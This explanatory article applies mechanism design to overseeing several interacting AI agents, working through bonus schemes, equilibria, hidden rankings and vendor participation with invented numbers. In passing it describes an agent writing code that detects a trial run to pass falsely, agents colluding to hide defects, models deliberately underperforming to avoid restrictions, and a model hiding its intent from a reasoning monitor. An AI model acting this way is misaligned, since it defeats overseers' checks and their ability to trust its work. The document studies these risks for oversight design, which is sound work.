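# Mechanism design for overseeing several interacting AI agents

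## The overseer, the agents and what a mechanism can do

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for parties whose choices the rule-maker cannot dictate and whose private information the rule-maker cannot see. For example, a seller who wants a painting to go to the bidder who values it most does not know how much each bidder values it, but she can choose an auction format that gives them a reason to bid honestly. Economists and computer scientists now apply mechanism design to AI agents, systems in which a language model plans and carries out a task with little human direction.

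The overseer, which economists call the "principal", is the person or organisation that sets the rules for the agents and cares about the result. The mechanism is the set of rules the overseer commits to in advance, covering what the agents may report or do and what reward or permission follows. The overseer chooses what the agents see, who moves first, who takes part and what each of them gets, but the agents choose their own actions, and the overseer must accept whatever they do under those rules.

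Having several agents makes oversight a different problem as well as a larger one. *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, in which the Cooperative AI Foundation describes research it wants to fund, treats collusion and cascading failures as properties of a whole population of agents. It warns that oversight designed for single agents may not scale to populations.

### Three agents and a piece of software

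Suppose a firm sets one AI agent to write a piece of software, another to test it and a third to deploy it. Nobody at the firm reads the code or the test logs, so the firm sees only whether the software works in a trial run. Each agent can do its part carefully or cut corners. Being careful uses one unit of a resource, such as computing time, that the agent could use for another task that also earns reward. The firm offers each agent a bonus, a reward it gives only if the joint task succeeds. The numbers in this example are invented.

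| Careful agents | Chance that the software works | Added by the last careful agent | Bonus above which that agent's care pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 |

The last column is the cost of care divided by what care adds to the chance of success. Care adds more when the other agents are careful too, so economists would call the agents' care complements. For example, thorough testing does little for code that the deploying agent then installs wrongly. Each agent's choice also affects the other agents' payoffs, which is called an externality. If the tester is careless while the other two agents are careful, everyone's chance of a bonus falls from 0.9 to 0.4, but the tester bears only its own share of that loss.

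With a bonus of 2.2, an agent whose two colleagues are careful gets 0.9 × 2.2 − 1 = 0.98 from care and 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.88 from cutting corners, so it does better by being careful. Care by all three is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. Carelessness by all three is also an equilibrium, because a lone careful agent would get 0.2 × 2.2 − 1 = −0.56, compared with 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.22 for cutting corners. Under the same contract, the software could therefore work nine times in ten or only one time in ten, depending on which equilibrium the agents reach.

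A mechanism like this achieves partial implementation, meaning that the intended outcome is an equilibrium but may not be the only one. Unique implementation is stronger, because the intended outcome must be the only equilibrium (many economists use "full implementation" for closely related requirements). A bonus of 11 per agent would achieve unique implementation here, because each agent would then do better by taking care whatever the other two did. It would also raise the firm's total payment for each success from 6.6 to 33.

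The agents may not belong to the firm. If the tester comes from a vendor that could earn 0.5 by renting it to someone else, then 0.5 is the vendor's outside option, or what it gets if it does not take part. A vendor that expects 0.98 from the careful equilibrium will take part, and one that expects 0.22 will not. So a firm that is unsure which equilibrium will occur is also unsure which agents will take part.

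### The revelation principle

An overseer could choose among many mechanisms, such as questionnaires, trial periods, bidding for tasks, and permissions that widen in stages. The revelation principle narrows the search to direct mechanisms, in which each agent reports its type (its private preferences, abilities and information) and receives a recommended action. For any outcome that arises in some equilibrium of some mechanism, there is a direct mechanism with the same outcome in which each agent does best by reporting honestly and following the recommendation.

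The proof starts with any mechanism and one of its equilibria. A new mechanism has each agent report its type, computes what an agent of that type would have sent and done in the original equilibrium, and recommends exactly that. An agent that lies about its type is only copying what another type did in that equilibrium. It could have done the same in the original mechanism, and because the original behaviour was an equilibrium, it would have gained nothing.

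Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, prove versions of this for one AI agent and for several. In their models, an agent reports, may then learn something, and then acts. The mechanism must therefore deter a double deviation, in which an agent understates its abilities, receives the permissions meant for a weaker system, and then uses the ability it hid. A report can be an evaluation score, a proposed action awaiting approval, a record built up during probation, or behaviour in training, so long as the overseer bases its later treatment of the agent on it.

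The principle secures only partial implementation. Its proof carries one equilibrium of the old mechanism over to the new one but doesn't rule out other equilibria. In the software case, the direct mechanism tells every agent to take care and pays each 2.2 on success. An agent does best to obey if its colleagues obey and to disobey if they don't, so there is also an equilibrium in which all of them disobey. This hardly matters with a single agent, because its best choice depends on nobody else's and a second equilibrium requires an exact tie. With several agents and complementary tasks, however, multiple equilibria are the usual case. Bergemann and colleagues state that they require only partial implementation and leave the stronger kind, which they think could also deter collusion, to later work.

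### Three ways for a mechanism to fail

In the bad equilibrium of the software case, each agent does what the contract makes best for it, given what the others do, and none of them lies or breaks a rule. The overseer's remedy is to change the contract, for example with larger bonuses, different bonuses for different agents, or a different order of moves.

A contract can also fail because an agent uses an action that nobody foresaw. The table above assumed two actions per agent. Suppose the writing agent has a third, which is to produce code that recognises the firm's trial run and returns the expected answers, so that the software always passes and then fails in use. If this trick costs 1.5, it yields 0.7 at a bonus of 2.2, less than the 0.98 that care yields beside careful colleagues. At a bonus of 11 the trick yields 9.5 and care yields 8.9, so the payment that removed the bad equilibrium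 has made fraud the best choice. An overseer that cannot list the agents' actions may prefer to look for a worst-case guarantee, the least it can receive across every case it regards as possible. The cost of robustness is what it gives up by demanding this guarantee instead of trusting the favourable case.

Finally, agents can deviate together, and equilibrium rules out only gains from deviating alone. Suppose that for each genuine defect the tester reports, the firm pays the tester 1 and takes 3 from the writer. A tester acting alone gains by reporting. But if the tester stays silent, it loses 1 and the writer saves 3, so both are better off if the writer repays the silence with a favour worth between 1 and 3. The firm then ships the defect. This is a side agreement, meaning an arrangement agents make outside the mechanism to coordinate reports, actions or participation. A mechanism is collusion-proof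 if no feasible side agreement benefits the agents who would join it.

Agents may reach the same result without communicating. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys experiments in which independent pricing algorithms came to keep prices above the competitive level. This matters for any scheme that uses one agent to check another. Under peer scoring, the overseer rewards an agent's report by how well it predicts other agents' reports. Under coupled rewards, one agent's incentive depends on another agent's action. Both give the agents something to gain from coordinating.

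### What a reward is, and who sets it

The bonus is money for an employee, but it can be several different things for an AI agent. The theory's predictions are more reliable for some of these than for others.

A training signal is a number that training uses to make the actions that earned it more likely in future. A permission works at once, by changing what the agent can do. Bergemann and colleagues represent both with a reward schedule that assigns a payoff to each action, using finite numbers for training and minus infinity for a prohibited action. Compute and further tasks are rewards only if the agent's behaviour already tends towards something that more compute or work would help it achieve. Money normally goes to the agent's owner, so a payment is an incentive for a person or a company, who may respond by retraining, replacing or withdrawing the agent.

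An overseer's role determines which of these it can use. A developer controls the training signal. A deployer, like the firm in the example, often cannot retrain the model it rents but controls the model's tasks, tools and budget. A platform where many owners' agents interact can decide which agents to admit and what to charge. The overseer may itself be an AI system. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) analyses a supervisor agent that splits a job into parts, assigns them to specialised agents and combines the results.

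That supervisor sees little of what its subordinates do. Each subordinate works from a limited context window (the text it can take into account), much of which the supervisor never receives. The supervisor also cannot tell from a model's parameters how it will behave, and it may receive only part of the reasoning behind an answer, or an explanation composed afterwards. Rauba and colleagues divide the resulting problems into two old categories from economics: hidden information (adverse selection), which concerns what the agent knows about itself before the overseer delegates, and hidden action (moral hazard), which concerns what it does afterwards.

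### How AI agents differ from employees

An employer can usually guess what an employee wants, such as pay, leisure or a career. An overseer's guess about an AI agent is much less reliable, because training produces the agent's tendencies without anyone writing them down. Hadfield and Koh note that we know these systems are optimisers but cannot be sure what they are optimising. The overseer therefore has to design the mechanism for a range of possible preferences, including some under which the agent would like the project to fail.

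The overseer is also uncertain about each agent's ability. An agent can hide its ability to find a security hole, but without that ability it cannot pass a test that requires finding one. Bergemann and colleagues model ability as a certificate that its holder can withhold but not forge, and they point to experiments in which models deliberately underperformed after learning that a high score would bring restrictions. This assumption makes the overseer's task much easier, because it means agents can understate their ability but not overstate it. It depends on the quality of the tests, however, since a model that has seen the answers in training can pass without the ability.

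Unlike a person, one trained model can also run as many copies, so the firm in the example might well use the same model to write, test and deploy. Copies tend to share blind spots, so the tester may miss the same errors the writer missed. Copies may also coordinate more easily, whether helpfully or harmfully, because each can predict what the others will do from what it would do itself.

A designer can increase a training reward without limit and without spending money, a fact Bergemann and colleagues use in one of their constructions. If the firm trained its own agents, a bonus of 11 would cost no more than a bonus of 2.2, and the firm could easily remove the bad equilibrium. The trick with the trial run would still be possible, and the larger reward would encourage it. When the reward is compute, or cash for an outside vendor, the designer has to consider its cost, as economists usually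 do.

### Whether incentives govern AI agents

All of this assumes that AI agents respond to rewards in roughly the way the theory requires. Kolt (2026) doubts this on two grounds in *Governing AI Agents*, a law-review article otherwise sympathetic to the principal-agent framework.

Incentive design relies on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money." A developer could perhaps make an agent care about its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that incentive contracts exist to manage. Kolt also argues that incentives address the wrong fault. They are meant to correct bad motives, such as those of a chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense, but a customer-service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case usually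 lacks competence, which a bonus would not give it.

Bergemann and colleagues offer three readings of "AI preferences", which answer different parts of this. On the literal reading, preferences are whatever training has reinforced. They need not involve money or selfishness, so the point about self-interest loses most of its force. Bergemann and colleagues concede that these preferences are often opaque, but their theory already treats preferences as unknown. They add that incentives can shape an agent even if it doesn't understand its situation. If a developer retrains or removes the systems it catches misbehaving, the ones that misbehave unobserved remain, and their behavior can look just like calculation. They cite a case in which a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning learned to hide its intent while it went on exploiting the task.

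On the metaphorical reading, an agent has preferences if its choices are consistent enough for a utility function to summarise them, whatever happens inside the system. Whether models' choices are that consistent is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Bergemann and colleagues cite findings that language models' choices often pass standard consistency tests and become more transitive as models grow, but also note that measured preferences can shift with the prompt. Hadfield and Koh cite work that disputes whether models have stable preferences at all, and tests of strategic economic reasoning in which the best model of 2024 did only 33% better than guessing. The 33% figure is old for this field and should carry little weight now.

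On the normative reading, preference maximisation is a benchmark. Agents that compete in markets will come under pressure to choose coherently, because rivals can exploit those that do not. This forecast about future systems is plausible, but it does not help an overseer who has to manage today's systems.

Consistent choice is not enough. For a mechanism to work, the reward must also change what the agent does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested this by giving seven models pairs of prompts for the same piece of writing or translation, identical except for the outcome that would follow from success, such as a number of lives saved. Blind judges then compared the results to see whether the models did better work for the outcomes they preferred. The paper reports a gap between preference and behaviour. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) offers similar evidence. In 240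 runs with two models, it compared neutral and motivational wording, each with either a fixed small model or a scheme for allocating resources. On scheduling tasks, the only kind with room for improvement, the small model succeeded 60% of the time with neutral wording and 53% with motivational wording. With the allocation scheme, both figures rose to 100%. That gain may have little to do with motivation, since the scheme can assign a more able model to the task. If so, the result would instead support Kolt's point about competence.

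Other experiments fit the theory better. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews a study by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models played both employer and worker. The employers favoured enforceable incentive contracts over arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation moved behaviour closer to the predicted equilibrium. The review also describes work by Phelps and Ranson in which a model's earlier alignment training could override what its current user wanted. An overseer who adds a reward is therefore adding it to dispositions the model already has.

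Kolt's objection seems right about promises and much weaker about training and permissions. Telling an agent that good work will earn a tip, or save lives, is a poor basis for a mechanism. A permission works regardless of what the agent cares about, because an agent without access to the production server cannot deploy to it. Training works by selection, although it may select for something the overseer did not intend. Kolt is correct that a reward cannot create ability, but the theory does not assume that it can. In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, the overseer may only recommend actions that the agent is able to perform. When an agent fails, though, the overseer often cannot tell whether it was unable or unwilling, and much of the theory is about distinguishing the two.

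### Where the idea comes from

Leonid Hurwicz began the theory of mechanism design in the early 1960s, and Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson developed it in the 1970s and 1980s. The three shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2007 (The Irish Times, 2007). Maskin is best known for asking when a designer can make every equilibrium acceptable, which is the question behind unique implementation. The principal-agent literature, on owners who delegate to managers they cannot watch, grew over the same period, and Kolt names a 1976 paper by Michael Jensen and William Meckling as its classic. In 2019 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied the economics of incomplete contracts to AI. Like a contract, a reward function never covers every circumstance that matters, so an agent that maximises the reward as written may still do something its designer never wanted. The UK AI Security Institute,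 a government body, adopts that framing in its research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, and draws open problems from it. The institute calls for incentives that steer strategic agents to desirable equilibria, safety mechanisms that hold up when an AI has actions its overseer did not anticipate, and ways to stop agents from colluding with the systems that monitor them. It also asks what would make one AI model's check on another "independent". The institute has since helped to fund the paper by Bergemann, Koh and Morris.

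## Payments that leave good work as the only equilibrium

In the software example, a bonus of 11 for each agent made careful work the only equilibrium and cost the firm 33 for every success. The firm can get the same guarantee for little more than 17 by paying the agents unequally. It offers just over 10 to one agent, just over 5 to another and just over 2 to the last, and lets each see what the others will get. Winter (2004) explained in *Incentives and Discrimination* why such a scheme works and why it must treat even identical agents differently.

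### Winter's model

Winter's model has n agents, each with one task. The agents decide simultaneously whether to work, at a cost c, or to shirk, at no cost. If k of them work, the joint project succeeds with probability p(k), which rises with k. The overseer sees only whether the project succeeds, so it promises each agent a bonus on success and nothing on failure. Letting the agents act in sequence reduces the total bonuses needed.

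In the basic version, a task succeeds for certain if its agent works and with probability α if the agent shirks. The project succeeds only if every task does, so p(k) = α^(n−k). With three agents and α = 1/2, the project succeeds with probability 0.125 if nobody works, 0.25 if one agent works, 0.5 if two do and 1 if all three do. The efforts are complements because each additional worker raises the chance of success by more than the one before, first by 0.125, then by 0.25 and then by 0.5. The illustrations below use these figures and set c = 1.

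Suppose the overseer asks only for partial implementation. An agent whose colleagues all work gets b × p(n) − c from working and b × p(n−1) from shirking, where b is its bonus. It is willing to work if b is at least c / (p(n) − p(n−1)), which here is 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. The project always succeeds when everyone works, so the overseer pays all three bonuses, for a total of 6.

As in the software example, however, everyone shirking is also an equilibrium at these bonuses. An agent who worked while the others shirked would get −0.5, compared with 0.25 for shirking too. If everyone shirks, the project succeeds one time in eight.

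### Removing shirking one agent at a time

To rule this out, the overseer needs an agent, A, that would work even if nobody else did. Working alone, A adds p(1) − p(0) = 0.125 to the chance of success, so it needs a bonus of 1 / 0.125 = 8. A's effort adds more if other agents also work, so with a bonus of 8 it works whatever they do.

Agent B can see A's contract and can infer that A will work. B's effort therefore adds at least p(2) − p(1) = 0.25, and a bonus of 4 is enough. Agent C can infer that both A and B will work, so its effort adds 0.5 and it needs only 2. In general, the agent at rank i gets c / (p(i) − p(i−1)). The three bonuses come to 14, which is 8 more than partial implementation costs. (At exactly these amounts each agent is indifferent, so the overseer must add a very small sum to each bonus. The totals here leave it out.)

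Economists call this method "divide and conquer". No cheaper set of public bonuses gives the same guarantee. If every bonus were below 8, there would be an equilibrium in which everyone shirked, so at least one agent must get 8. If the other two bonuses were both below 4, there would be an equilibrium in which only the agent with 8 worked. And if the last bonus were below 2, its holder would shirk while the other two worked. Equal public bonuses would have to be 8 each, or 24 in all.

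The total payment rises steeply with team size. With ten agents and the same α, partial implementation costs 20, while the ranked bonuses range from 2 to 1,024 and total 2,046.

The elimination also fails if the writing agent in the software example can fake the trial run. The other agents' care then doesn't raise their chance of a bonus, so even a bonus of 10 no longer guarantees that they will take care.

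### Why identical agents get unequal pay

A, B and C have the same costs and abilities, but their bonuses differ because each can count on a different number of colleagues to work. A must be willing to work without any assurance that the others will, while C can count on both A and B. Once the overseer has paid A enough to remove any doubt that A will work, paying B and C extra to cover that doubt would waste money.

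Winter proves that every optimal scheme gives every agent a different bonus if and only if each additional worker adds more than the one before. Small differences between agents can then determine which agent gets which bonus. In lecture slides from 2024, Winter gives three agents costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002 and finds optimal bonuses of 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004, with the largest going to the agent with the lowest cost.

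The inequality disappears when efforts are substitutes, meaning that each agent's effort is worth less when the others also work. Suppose three agents look for bugs in the same file, and the chance of success is 0.125, 0.625, 0.875 or 1 as the number of workers rises from none to three. The third worker adds only 0.125, so each agent needs a bonus of 8 to work when it expects both colleagues to work. An agent that expected both to shirk would be more willing to work, because its effort would add 0.5. The bonus that sustains the good equilibrium therefore eliminates all the others, and every agent gets the same bonus. The overseer has no coordination problem, but it pays 24 in total because each agent is tempted to rely on the others' work.

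*Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025), a survey of how to compute contracts, uses "submodular" reward functions to describe substitutes of this sort and "supermodular" ones to describe complements. It concentrates on families of functions that exclude complements. Equal pay can be costly there too, but for a different reason. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2026) compares the best profit an overseer can make with and without a rule that everyone it hires gets the same payment. For a broad class of complement-free functions, the worst-case ratio between the two grows slowly, in proportion to log n / log log n. The paper's model lets the overseer choose which equilibrium occurs, so the gaps in pay come from differences in cost and contribution. In Winter's example, where the agents are identical, equal pay costs nothing extra if the overseer can choose the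 equilibrium and 10 extra if it cannot.

Substitutes give less protection when the overseer has a contract with only some of the parties. Li (2026), in *Contracting against a Non-contractible Outsider*, studies a contract with one agent whose payoff also depends on an outsider. For example, a government subsidises a domestic firm but cannot tax its foreign competitor. If the domestic firm produces more, the foreign firm cuts back, which makes the extra domestic output more profitable. But if the domestic firm expects its competitor to keep its output unchanged, a subsidy calculated on the assumption that the competitor will cut back is too small, and neither firm changes its output. An overseer could face the same problem when its agent competes with other people's agents on a platform.

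### Hiding the ranking

Winter assumes that each agent can see the other agents' contracts. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2021) lets the overseer make offers privately, so each agent knows its own bonus but not the others'. The cheapest scheme then pays identical agents almost the same amount, and it costs less than Winter's.

The bonus an agent needs is its cost divided by what it expects its work to add. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be first, second or third in the ranking, and expects only the agents ahead of it to work. It then expects to add (0.125 + 0.25 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.292, and needs a bonus of 3.43. Three such bonuses total 10.3, compared with 14 under the public ranking. For n identical agents, each needs a bonus of n × c / (p(n) − p(0)). With ten agents, the total is about 100 instead of 2,046.

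Hiding the ranks saves money because of the division used to calculate the bonus. Telling an agent that it is first raises the bonus it needs from 3.43 to 8, and telling it that it is second raises the bonus to 4, while telling it that it is last lowers the bonus only to 2. These three bonuses average 4.67, so an overseer pays more on average if it reveals the ranks.

If the overseer announced a bonus of 3.43 for everyone, shirking by everyone would again be an equilibrium, because a lone worker's effort would be worth only 0.125 × 3.43 = 0.43 to it, less than the effort's cost of 1. To rule this out, at least one agent must have reason to work whatever the others do. Halac and colleagues arrange this with a lottery. The overseer secretly draws a whole number from 0 to m − 1 and a random ranking of the agents. It then privately gives each agent a number, equal to the draw plus that agent's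 rank, and a bonus that depends on this number.

An agent with the number 1 knows that it is first and gets 8. An agent with the number 2 is either first or second, with equal chances, and gets 5.33. An agent with a number from 3 to m cannot tell which rank it has and gets 3.43. Agents with the two highest numbers get 2.67 and 2. An agent with the number 1 works whatever the others do. An agent with the number 2 can therefore expect any agent with the number 1 to work, so working is worthwhile for it too, and the same reasoning applies to each higher number in turn.

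The numbers are as important as the bonuses. If agents saw only their bonuses, nearly all would see 3.43 and expect their colleagues to see the same, so they could all shirk together as before.

A larger m makes the scheme cheaper, because fewer agents learn anything about their rank, but it also lengthens the chain of reasoning.

| Possible draws (m) | Rounds of reasoning needed | Expected total paid |
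|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 12.1 |
| 10 | 12 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 102 | 10.3 |

The figure of 10.3 is therefore a limit the overseer can approach. It holds when efforts are complements, the project can only succeed or fail, and the overseer commits to the lottery. The agents' costs may differ somewhat. With the probabilities used here, Halac and colleagues' condition implies that hiding ranks saves money unless each agent's cost is at least four times that of the next cheapest.

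The agents must also be unable to prove their contract terms to each other. Halac and colleagues show that if they can, there is an equilibrium in which every agent discloses its terms, because the others would assume the worst about an agent that kept quiet. The overseer then does no better than with public contracts, and the bill returns to 14. Halac and colleagues suggest that this may be why many firms forbid employees to discuss their pay.

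An overseer that can also hide an agent's own bonus from it can reduce the expected bill further. Suppose each agent has a one-in-ten chance of being "favoured", and a favoured agent gets 8 on success. Any other agent gets 200 if both its colleagues are favoured, and otherwise nothing. Both colleagues are favoured one time in a hundred, and they then certainly work, so the agent's own effort is worth 0.01 × 200 × 0.5 = 1, which just covers its cost. The expected bill is 7.8, and it falls towards 6 as favoured agents become rarer. The guarantee then adds almost nothing to the bill for partial implementation. Halac and colleagues think hiding bonuses may be unrealistic for employees, who normally know their own terms. A developer need not show an AI agent its reward rule, but the agent would have to know the odds and respond to a 1% chance of a large reward.

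### Copies of one model

An overseer that runs three copies of one model seems well placed to use the lottery. It writes each copy's instructions, so it can give each copy a number and a bonus and leave out the other copies' terms. The copies also have the same costs and abilities, so none has reason to think it ranks above the others.

Keeping the terms secret would be harder. Agents that work on a joint task usually share files, logs or messages, and a copy could paste its instructions into any of them. The other copies would have no proof that the instructions were real, since a copy could invent a number, but copies of a model that usually tells the truth might well believe each other, and the secrecy would then be lost. Another difficulty is that with 100 possible draws, a typical agent has to follow about 50 steps of reasoning, each of which assumes that its colleagues have followed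 the step before. An overseer could reasonably settle for three possible draws and a bill of 12.1.

The copies might also decide as a single agent. Winter's slides consider such an agent, which performs every task and bears every cost. To prefer working on all three tasks to working on none, it needs a total bonus of 3 / (1 − 0.125) = 3.43, about a quarter of the 14 that three separate agents require. Copies with the same instructions may behave much like this single agent. If each expects the others to choose as it does, it compares everyone working with everyone shirking, and a bonus of 1.14 each is enough.

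An overseer cannot easily rely on both ideas, because the lottery gives the copies different numbers and sometimes different bonuses, which weakens their reason to expect each other to make the same choice. The cheaper approach also fails if the copies do not reason this way, or if their different roles lead them to different choices.

### Whether agents would choose the good equilibrium anyway

All of these payments may seem unnecessary. With bonuses of 2, each agent gets 1 if everyone works and 0.25 if everyone shirks, so they all prefer the first outcome and might be expected to reach it. Winter's results give this objection some support. He also considers a stricter "strong equilibrium", in which no group of agents can gain by changing its behaviour together. Everyone shirking is not a strong equilibrium, because all three agents would gain if they switched to work together. Winter shows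 that if agents can coordinate in this way, the low bonus is enough for each of them.

But an agent's promise to work is weak evidence that it will. An agent that intends to shirk also gains if its colleagues work, so it has the same reason to make the promise. Agents that can reliably make agreements with each other can also collude against the overseer.

Game theorists study the same problem in the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both hunting stag is the "payoff-dominant" equilibrium, because it gives both of them more. Both hunting hare is "risk-dominant" if a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare does better by hunting hare. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) reviews this theory as part of a study of how stable coordination between language models is when someone corrupts their public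 information. In models where players adapt over time, small but persistent shocks can lead a population to the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run, even though everyone would be better off in the payoff-dominant one.

In the three-agent example, if colleagues choose independently, an agent offered a bonus of 2.2 should work only if it thinks each colleague is at least 91% likely to work. This threshold falls to 63% with a bonus of 3 and 41% with a bonus of 4. An overseer that does not want to pay enough to guarantee work can therefore pay enough that agents still work despite some doubt about their colleagues.

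In a larger team, each agent needs more confidence that every other agent will work. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), groups of ten language-model agents played a game in which each chose an effort from 0 to 10 and received twice the lowest effort in the group minus its own. If everyone chooses 10, each gets 10, but if one agent chooses 0, the other nine lose 10 each. An agent does better on average by choosing 10 rather than 0 only if each of the other nine is at least about 93% likely to choose 10. The paper finds that behaviour in games like this predicts how well teams of models perform on scientific work. If so, an overseer could use such games as a quick test before setting bonuses.

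Language models do not all choose the same equilibrium. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) included two stag hunts among its games. In one, cooperating is the better choice only if a player is at least two-thirds sure that its partner will cooperate, and in the other the threshold is three-quarters. The paper reports that cooperation differed both between providers and between generations of models.

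The best evidence on effort in teams comes from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. In its main game, each of two agents can either answer its own question for a reward of 0.35 or, at a cost, look up a hidden hazard in the other agent's task and warn that agent. If both look up the hazards and use the warnings, each gets 0.65 minus the cost. If only one looks, it gets no reward for doing so. Both agents answering their own questions is always an equilibrium, and both looking up hazards is also an equilibrium if the cost is at most 0.15.

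The paper first varied the agent's share of the team's reward while a scripted partner always did its part. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra changed their behaviour close to the share at which looking up became worthwhile, with average errors between 0.013 and 0.030. These models seem to choose according to thresholds like the ones Winter calculates, at least when they have no reason to doubt their partner.

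With both agents free to choose, the models differed much more. When a lookup cost nothing, Opus 4.8 always made one, and its team succeeded in 93% of episodes. Sol still made one 99% of the time when it cost 0.15. Fable 5 made one 56% of the time when it was free and 6% of the time when it cost 0.15, and its teams never succeeded. There were only 45 episodes for each model at each cost, but the differences are too large to be chance.

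With the scripted partner, Fable 5 looked up the hazard in 98% of the cases where doing so left it worse off, so unwillingness to help cannot alone explain its behavior. It probably held back when its partner was free to choose because it doubted that partner, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways. The payoffs fit this reading. An agent that cares only about its own reward should look up the hazard if doing so costs nothing and it is at least 70% sure that its partner will do the same. At a cost of 0.15, it has to be completely sure. Sol took that risk almost every time, and Fable 5 almost never did. An overseer that has tested its agents and found that they behave like Sol could therefore probably pay the low bonus, while one that rents untested agents has good reason to pay more.

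## Agents that can decline, wait or leave

Winter's bonuses go to agents that already belong to a team and only have to choose how hard to work. An overseer often has to persuade agents to join first, and one agent's reason to join can depend on which others join.

An AI agent can refuse a task, or its owner can withdraw the agent. An agent can also accept a task but effectively decline it by hiding an ability the task requires.

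When a model refuses a task, the closest equivalent to an outside option is the reward it gets in training for refusing. The developer can change this reward but may not want to lower it much, because the model should refuse harmful tasks and tasks it would do badly. When an owner withdraws an agent, the outside option is usually money the agent could earn elsewhere, so the economic models below fit this case best. The case where an agent hides its ability is harder to handle, because the overseer sees only that the agent has joined. The overseer can reward agents for showing an ability, but penalising failure would also penalise agents that are simply less able.

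### Two vendors and a shared workspace

Suppose a firm runs a workspace where AI agents from different vendors can pass work to one another while the firm monitors them. Two vendors, A and B, are deciding whether to join. Joining uses capacity that would earn 4 elsewhere. In the workspace, that capacity earns 6 if the other vendor also joins and nothing if it doesn't. Each vendor therefore gains 2 by joining if the other joins too, and loses 4 if it joins alone.

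If the firm could count on both vendors to join, it could charge each a fee of 2 and collect 4. But at that fee, both staying out is also an equilibrium, because a vendor that joined alone would lose 6. To rule this out, the firm has to pay one vendor 4, so that joining is worthwhile even if the other stays out. The other vendor then knows the first will join and is willing to pay 2. The firm loses 2 on a project that creates 4 of value, while the first vendor gains 6 and the second breaks even. (As with Winter's bonuses, the firm must add a very small sum to break ties.) If the firm had to offer both vendors the same terms, it would have to pay each of them 4 and would lose 8.

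This applies divide and conquer to joining instead of effort. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) studies what an overseer loses when it cannot choose the equilibrium or cannot offer different terms to different agents. The loss depends on whether agents become more or less eager to join as others join.

Suppose the vendors compete for the same customers, so that joining is worth 5 to a lone vendor and 2 to each of two. At a fee just under 2, each vendor gains by joining whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to join, and the firm collects nearly 4. Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, gives the general result that if each further joiner lowers the value of joining, the cheapest terms that make full participation an equilibrium also make it the only one. As with substitute efforts, an agent willing to join when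 everybody else does is also willing when fewer do. The result requires the overseer to have a contract with every party whose choice matters.

### Which agent to win over first

Vendors rarely gain equally from each other. Suppose A gains 9 from B's presence and B gains 3 from A's, so the two benefits still add up to 12. The firm should now secure B first by paying it the full 4, then charge A 5, which earns the firm 1. If it secured A first, it would have to pay A 4 and B 1, and would lose 5.

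*Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities* (Bernstein and Winter, 2010) extends this rule to any number of agents by comparing them in pairs. Agent A "beats" agent B if B values A's presence more than A values B's. If the results are consistent, the overseer ranks the agents by their number of wins and pays each one just enough that it would join if only the higher-ranked agents did. The top-ranked agent may not be the one that benefits the others most in total, as one of the paper's four-agent examples shows. If the results form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, no ranking respects every result, so the overseer picks the one whose violations cost least.

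When there is no circle, Bernstein and Winter's formula gives the total payment as the sum of the outside options, minus half the sum of all the benefits that agents give each other, minus half the sum of the differences within each pair. For A and B the total is 8 − 6 − 3 = −1, which is the firm's gain of 1. With equal benefits it is 8 − 6 − 0 = 2, the loss found earlier. If all the benefit ran one way, it would be 8 − 6 − 6 = −4, and the guarantee would cost nothing. An overseer that can choose its agents therefore has some reason to prefer lopsided relationships. Shopping mall owners seem to reason similarly. Bernstein and Winter cite data showing that anchor stores, the large shops that draw customers for the others, occupy over 58% of mall space but pay 10% of the rent.

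Agents also differ in how much they contribute. In an example from Halac, two investors can put 1 and 2 units of capital into a project, and could earn 10% on it elsewhere. The project succeeds with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on whether it raises 1, 2 or 3 units. The cheapest way to guarantee that both invest is to promise the larger investor 15% and the smaller one 10%, for a total of 0.4. Securing the smaller investor first would require promising that investor 30% and would raise the total to 0.5. The same arithmetic would apply to vendors that contribute different amounts of computing power. Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* derives a ranking for a much larger class of problems and finds it optimal for any overseer that is pessimistic enough about which equilibrium will occur.

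The second vendor has to know about the first vendor's payment, or it has no reason to expect the first vendor to take part. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium when each agent sees only its own offer and an unexpected offer does not change its beliefs about the others' offers. The overseer in Halac and colleagues' model could use secrecy to save money only because it had committed to a lottery whose odds the agents knew.

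### Refunds and threats

The firm could avoid most of this expense by making its terms depend on how many vendors join. It could charge each vendor just under 2 if both join, and promise slightly more than 4 to a vendor that joins alone. Each vendor then gains by joining, whether or not the other does, so both join. The firm collects nearly 4 and never has to make the promised payment.

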